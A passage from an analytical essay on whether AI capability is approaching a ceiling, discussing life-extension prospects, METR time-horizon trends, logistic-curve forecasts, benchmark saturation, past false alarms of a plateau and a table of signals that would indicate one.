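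Progress in whole animals has been less impressive. According to a lifespan.io article quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Road to Greater Human Longevity is Longer than Desired*, no advanced treatment, including reprogramming, has outperformed the drug rapamycin or simply eating less. Biologists have known since the 1930s that rats live longer on less food. More capable AI might find something better, but so might the combination experiments on mice that Wood recommends, which take about as long as a mouse lives.

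### Olshansky's case against radical life extension

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that life expectancy in rich countries is close to the limit of what ordinary medicine can achieve. He and three colleagues tested this in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024), using three decades of mortality data from the places where people live longest. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, which some rich countries achieved in the twentieth century.

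They found that the rise had slowed since 1990 in almost all of these places. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men in any country were likely to reach 100 this century, unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Gompertz's law helps explain why. Japanese women already live to about 87 on average. Raising that to 110 would require cutting their death rates by about 86% at every age, and doctors already prevent most of the deaths that are easy to prevent.

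Critics reply that earlier predictions of a limit were wrong. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by almost two and a half years per decade for 160 years, passing one supposed maximum after another. But the slowdown since 1990 has weakened the critics' case, and a long trend is not by itself a reason to expect that people will keep finding ways to continue it.

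A better objection is that Olshansky's data come from a period when nobody had a treatment for ageing, so they can show the effect of treating one disease at a time but not of slowing all of them at once. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive then will live to 150. Olshansky accepts much of the objection, since he supports research on slowing ageing and made an exception for it in his conclusion. His paper is strong evidence that improving present medicine won't extend life radically, but weak evidence about what a new kind of medicine could do.

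### What patients would still gain on a plateau

If AI stopped improving at the end of 2026, patients would notice little difference for years. A drug that entered its first human trial that December and took the median 8.3 years would reach them in 2035. Until then, nearly all new drugs would come from molecules that researchers had already designed. A crash in the AI market could do damage sooner, because small drug companies might lose their funding in the middle of trials. PYMNTS counts $46 billion in AI drug investment and licensing deals in the first half of 2026, but Singh found that several of the largest partnerships announced in 2025 paid only 2% upfront.

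Chemists would still have the tools to design molecules for known targets more quickly than before, improve proteins they can test in a dish, and find new uses for old drugs. The specialised models behind these tools should keep improving as laboratories collect more data, even if general-purpose AI does not. Cheaper computing would also help. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1, companies would get about 60% more approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, provided they could pay for the extra phase 2 and phase 3 trials.

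Without better AI, treatments for diseases that scientists don't understand, such as Alzheimer's, would probably come later, as would the first drugs that modestly slow ageing. A plateau might delay them by years rather than decades, because trials would take much of the time in any case. Scientists could make up some of the delay by running more small early trials, sharing the results and measuring the same people from youth to old age. Hevolution, a foundation that funds ageing research, points out that doctors usually don't start screening people until later in life, although ageing starts much earlier.

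Making ten times as many discoveries like CRISPR, or raising life expectancy to 150 within a few decades, would almost certainly require much stronger AI. Even that might not be enough, because researchers would still have to test the treatments on people. A 70-year-old could miss such a treatment altogether if it were delayed by a decade, which is the best medical argument against deliberately stopping AI. The argument is weaker if progress stops at a technical limit, because nobody chooses that. Governments could also have paid for the TAME trial ten years ago, without stronger AI.

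## Which observations would indicate a ceiling

It would suggest a ceiling if several independent measures of ability stopped rising while developers kept putting more computing power, data and research effort into frontier models. The inputs have to keep growing because ability can also level off when they stop, and several measures are needed because a single one can go flat while AI keeps improving.

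A rough calculation shows how much it helps to have several measures. Start with a 5% chance that AI has reached a ceiling, borrowing the appliedAI Institute's figure for a plateau within three years. Suppose that a given measure would stay flat for six months 90% of the time if there were a ceiling and 10% of the time if there weren't. Those two percentages are only illustrative. After n flat measures, the chance of a ceiling is:

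0.05 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ)

One flat measure raises the chance of a ceiling from 5% to 32%, two raise it to 81%, and three to 97%. But the formula assumes that the measures err independently. Most AI tests don't, because they consist largely of programming and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. If three coding tests went flat together, they would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. A flat measure of messier work would add much more evidence than another coding test.

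### What else could flatten the curve

A flat line with another cause would usually differ from a ceiling in at least one of three ways.

| Cause | Inputs to frontier AI | Scores on new, harder tests | Models not yet released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Keep growing | Flat | No better than released ones |
| Drop in funding | Shrink or stop growing | Rise slowly | Few, and little better |
| Deliberate pause | Chips remain, but developers use them for other things | Flat while the pause lasts | May be better than released ones |
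| Worn-out test | Keep growing | Rise | Better than released ones |

A drop in funding would be the easiest to recognise, because the big technology firms report their capital spending every quarter. A pause is harder to spot from outside. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount it gave to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Anyone who could see only the total would have thought the inputs were steady, and might have mistaken a long pause of this kind for a ceiling.

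The most capable models also reach the public late. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months without a better public model is therefore weak evidence of what developers can build.

METR spent 11 weeks that autumn reviewing Anthropic's internal data, where it could see both inputs and results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the review. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder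 Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help others go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the same secrecy would stop outsiders from confirming a ceiling.

### Why a ceiling would be hard to see coming

Under the simple equation for a cap on capability given earlier, ability follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

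Here y is ability at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date when y reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives:

logistic / exponential = 1 − y/K

Ability therefore falls below the exponential trend by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is only 10% below the trend at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling.

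The table applies this to METR's time horizon, assuming an initial doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Month | Exponential trend | With a 64-hour ceiling | Shortfall | Growth over the past four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours | 6% | |
| 4 | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 11% | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours | 20% | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 32 hours | 21.3 hours | 33% | 1.7 times |
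| 16 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 128 hours | 42.7 hours | 67% | 1.3 times |
| 24 | 256 hours | 51.2 hours | 80% | 1.2 times |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to detect the early shortfalls. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the interval grew in proportion to the horizon, a model measured at 32 hours in month 16 would have an interval of about 13 to 176 hours, which includes the 64 hours on the exponential trend. The interval would still include the trend in month 24, but only barely.

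Slowing improvement across a series of models would indicate a ceiling sooner than any single model could. But developers release models at irregular intervals, and some are much bigger improvements than others, so a slowdown would be hard to detect at first. By the time it was clear, AI would probably be more than halfway to the ceiling.

Progress could also stop more abruptly than it would on a logistic curve, for instance if developers suddenly ran out of suitable training data. Such a ceiling would be easier to recognise afterwards but would give even less warning.

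### A forecast of a plateau, and what happened next

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the turning point has already passed. It fits a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and puts the midpoint at 6 June 2025. METR had tried a similar curve and put the midpoint far in the future.

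Such a fit depends on which error it minimises. METR fits its exponential trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally whether a model's horizon is two minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts a hundred times as much as a one-minute error, and the few newest models largely determine the curve. By that measure their curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, partly because the two fits minimise different errors.

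The curve failed almost at once. It reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that midpoint, had a horizon of 137 minutes in the data of the time, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its wide uncertainty interval was above four and a half hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

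Ge and colleagues also offered a more careful forecast, in which the horizon depends on a base model's ability multiplied by the gains from reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. They estimated that base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and that the gains from reasoning would pass theirs on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

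At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 137 minutes would have grown to roughly seven hours by that July. The frontier was already more than twice that in May. Both forecasts were therefore too low. The forecast of a plateau was further off, since the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's November tests showed AI still improving after July.

The model's reasoning is more reliable than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows an S-curve that starts later than the last, the total keeps growing quickly until the final one passes its midpoint, then levels off. A long exponential trend is therefore evidence that new methods have kept arriving, but not that another is coming. They presented the work as a warning that the forecasts are fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was also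 plausible.

### When a test wears out

A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything on it right. Developers and researchers then switch to a harder one, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most benchmarks therefore can't show a long-term trend. It also cites a cautionary example from 2018, when language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

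R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which includes one test with little room left for improvement and one with a lot. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, AI scored 93% in 2025, above the experts' 81.2%. It can gain at most seven more points, so a flat score would be very weak evidence of a ceiling. On ReplicationBench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, the best systems scored below 20%. If that score stopped at 25% for two years while developers were trying to raise it, that would be much stronger evidence.

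METR designed the time horizon to stay useful longer than ordinary benchmarks, but its longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. Requiring a higher success rate lets the same tasks measure stronger models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that Mythos Preview had mastered METR's tasks only at the 50% level. Its horizon at 80% was about four hours, which leaves much more room to measure improvement, and 95% leaves more still. At very high success rates, though, a few faulty tasks can hold down the score of even a perfect model.

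Another problem is that the difficulty of METR's tasks does not rise steadily with their length. In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore needed a much smaller improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold.

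Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's trend. But nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take people more than 30 hours. If it climbs steeply, horizons could stall while AI kept improving at the old pace, and if it levels off, horizons could shoot up while ability barely changed. Before taking a stalled horizon for a ceiling, anyone would have to check how steeply difficulty rises at that task length. Fithian and Nguyen suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes people.

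They also found that repeated attempts provide less information than they seem to. When a model tried the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running each model more often would therefore do little to narrow METR's intervals. Narrowing them much would take new tasks, and METR has to find skilled people to spend days on each long one.

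### False alarms

METR's own figures contain a slowdown that could easily have passed for the start of a plateau. The doubling time between two models is:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

| Models | 50% horizon | Days between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 60 to 214 minutes | 164 | 89 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 to 320 minutes | 109 | 188 days |
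| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 320 to 719 minutes | 73 | 62 days |

At the end of 2025, progress seemed to have slowed to less than half its earlier speed. A doubling time of 188 days means growing about 1.6 times in four months, which in the logistic example would put AI nearly halfway to its ceiling. But the next model brought the fastest growth of the three steps.

The last step compares horizons calculated in different ways. The first three come from METR's January 2026 table, which puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes instead of the earlier 137, while the 719-minute figure includes the March correction of up to 20%. If that correction had cut Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, the false alarm would have looked even more convincing, because the slow step would have had a doubling time of more than 400 days and the fast one about 49 days.

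The 80% horizon gave a similar false signal. It was 26 minutes for GPT-5 and, as The Decoder reported, 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which could have suggested that AI was tackling longer tasks but had stopped becoming more reliable. A few months later, it was four hours for Mythos Preview, about nine times as long.

People also said publicly that AI progress was hitting a wall. In November 2024, Reuters and The Information reported that larger pretraining runs at leading developers were bringing smaller gains than expected. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's o1, released in full that December, could do tasks that take a person 40 minutes. By Lee's account, GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025. Many users found GPT-5 disappointing, which revived talk of a wall, but Claude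 Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a 12-hour horizon.

These claims were partly right. Ge and colleagues fitted a model in which the midpoint for base ability falls in the same month as the Reuters report. Marcus says his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters. The mistake was to infer a ceiling for AI as a whole from a slowdown in pretraining.

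Sudden jumps can also be misleading. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR had. Todd raises the possibility that Anthropic can't keep repeating the increase in training compute behind Mythos Preview. If so, progress would seem to stall in the months after its release even if the long-run trend had not changed.

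A return to slower growth wouldn't be a ceiling either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January figures, predicted that doubling times would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the doubling time went from four months back to seven, the horizon would still more than triple every year.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, could be the next model wrongly taken as a sign of a ceiling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results, it scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If AI progress had reached a plateau, most improvements would also be in price. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only about ten weeks earlier, and a company can choose to make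 a model cheaper instead of as capable as possible.

### Benchmark scores and everyday research

The main benchmark trends showed no sign of a ceiling in late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still rising by 14 to 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that OpenAI's models do better on the company's own version of the index than on the original. Epoch AI's lower figure is therefore the safer one. Among models that METR has tested, five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

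Naam argues that these trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He reports real horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, but converting ECI scores into 80% horizons gives roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmarks, so the gap is widening.

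Part of the gap arises because an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which would leave a factor of about three or four unexplained. Some of the rest is probably because the benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores every answer, the AI doesn't have to coordinate with anyone else, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. By the same logic, a flat graph would not show that AI had reached its limits in office work.

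The companies' own figures are more mixed than Naam's headline numbers. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates, and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a rough time horizon for each month.

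| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, OpenAI's real horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend. At 80% it barely grew, and at that pace would take about a year and a half to double. The 80% row is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, though the October value happens to agree with Naam's. If it is roughly right, agents have become much better at finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A ceiling may therefore appear first in dependability.

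The overall success rate in these data also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If they did equal numbers of both tasks, their overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the model.

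OpenAI acknowledges that researchers' choices may explain part of its reported gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Those choices could also hide progress and falsely suggest a ceiling. Researchers hand over harder work as models improve, so the success rate could stay flat for a year even though the agents were doing more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories of work, from 69% for communication to 43% for research infrastructure. Tracking each category separately would remove some of this distortion, provided the tasks within it didn't get harder too.

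A task can also count as a success when a person helped the agent. In September OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show whether its agents are improving.

Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite of Naam's. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* treats this as evidence that AI may soon take over its own development. But according to Infobae, METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and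 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Both accounts can be right, because people at Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. Naam's data show that AI's independent ability is low, but not that it has stopped rising, as a ceiling would require.

Researchers could look for a ceiling in people's productivity, but that is getting harder to measure. METR (2026) ran a trial in which 57 open-source developers listed tasks in advance, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR found that wider use of AI had made such comparisons less informative. One likely problem is that developers can leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, and AI may help most with those tasks.

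METR's newer "expenditure horizon" avoids some of these problems. It is the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement, counting labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the AI. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

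The six models that METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The measure has no maximum score, and AI results can be compared with those of the contest's human contributors. If humans kept finding improvements while several new generations of AI found no more than the last, the limit would probably be in the AI. If humans stalled too, the contest would have no room left for improvement.

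### Signals to watch

Most of these measures would have to stay flat for at least a year to be strong evidence of a ceiling, because growth in METR's time horizon has already slowed for several months without reaching one. The thresholds below are the author's own and don't come from METR, Epoch AI or the companies. Each applies only if training compute is still growing quickly.

| Measure | Value in 2026 | What would count for a ceiling | What else could explain it |
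|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rising 14 to 16 points a year | A rise of under 3 points in a year | Developers hold back their best models, or the component tests wear out |
| METR's 50% horizon | At least 16 hours | Less than one doubling in 18 months, on tasks long enough to measure it | A steep stretch of difficulty |
| METR's 80% horizon | About 4 hours for Mythos Preview | Less than one doubling in 18 months | Faulty tasks, or a steep stretch of difficulty |
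| OpenAI's success on two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46%, up from 23% in March | A rise of under 5 points in a year for the same kinds of work | Researchers hand over harder tasks |
| 80% horizon in everyday research | About 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI | No rise in two years | Unclear instructions or broken tools |
| METR's expenditure horizon | $0 to $3,300 | No rise over three generations of models | The contest runs out of possible improvements |
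| PaperArena, a test of research using scientific papers | 38.8%, against 83.5% for experts with PhDs | A score stuck below 60% for two years | Developers don't train for this kind of work |
| Pace of Anthropic's internal index | 1.9 times its rate before October 2025 | A year at less than a quarter of that earlier rate | Anthropic has finished catching up, or has paused training |
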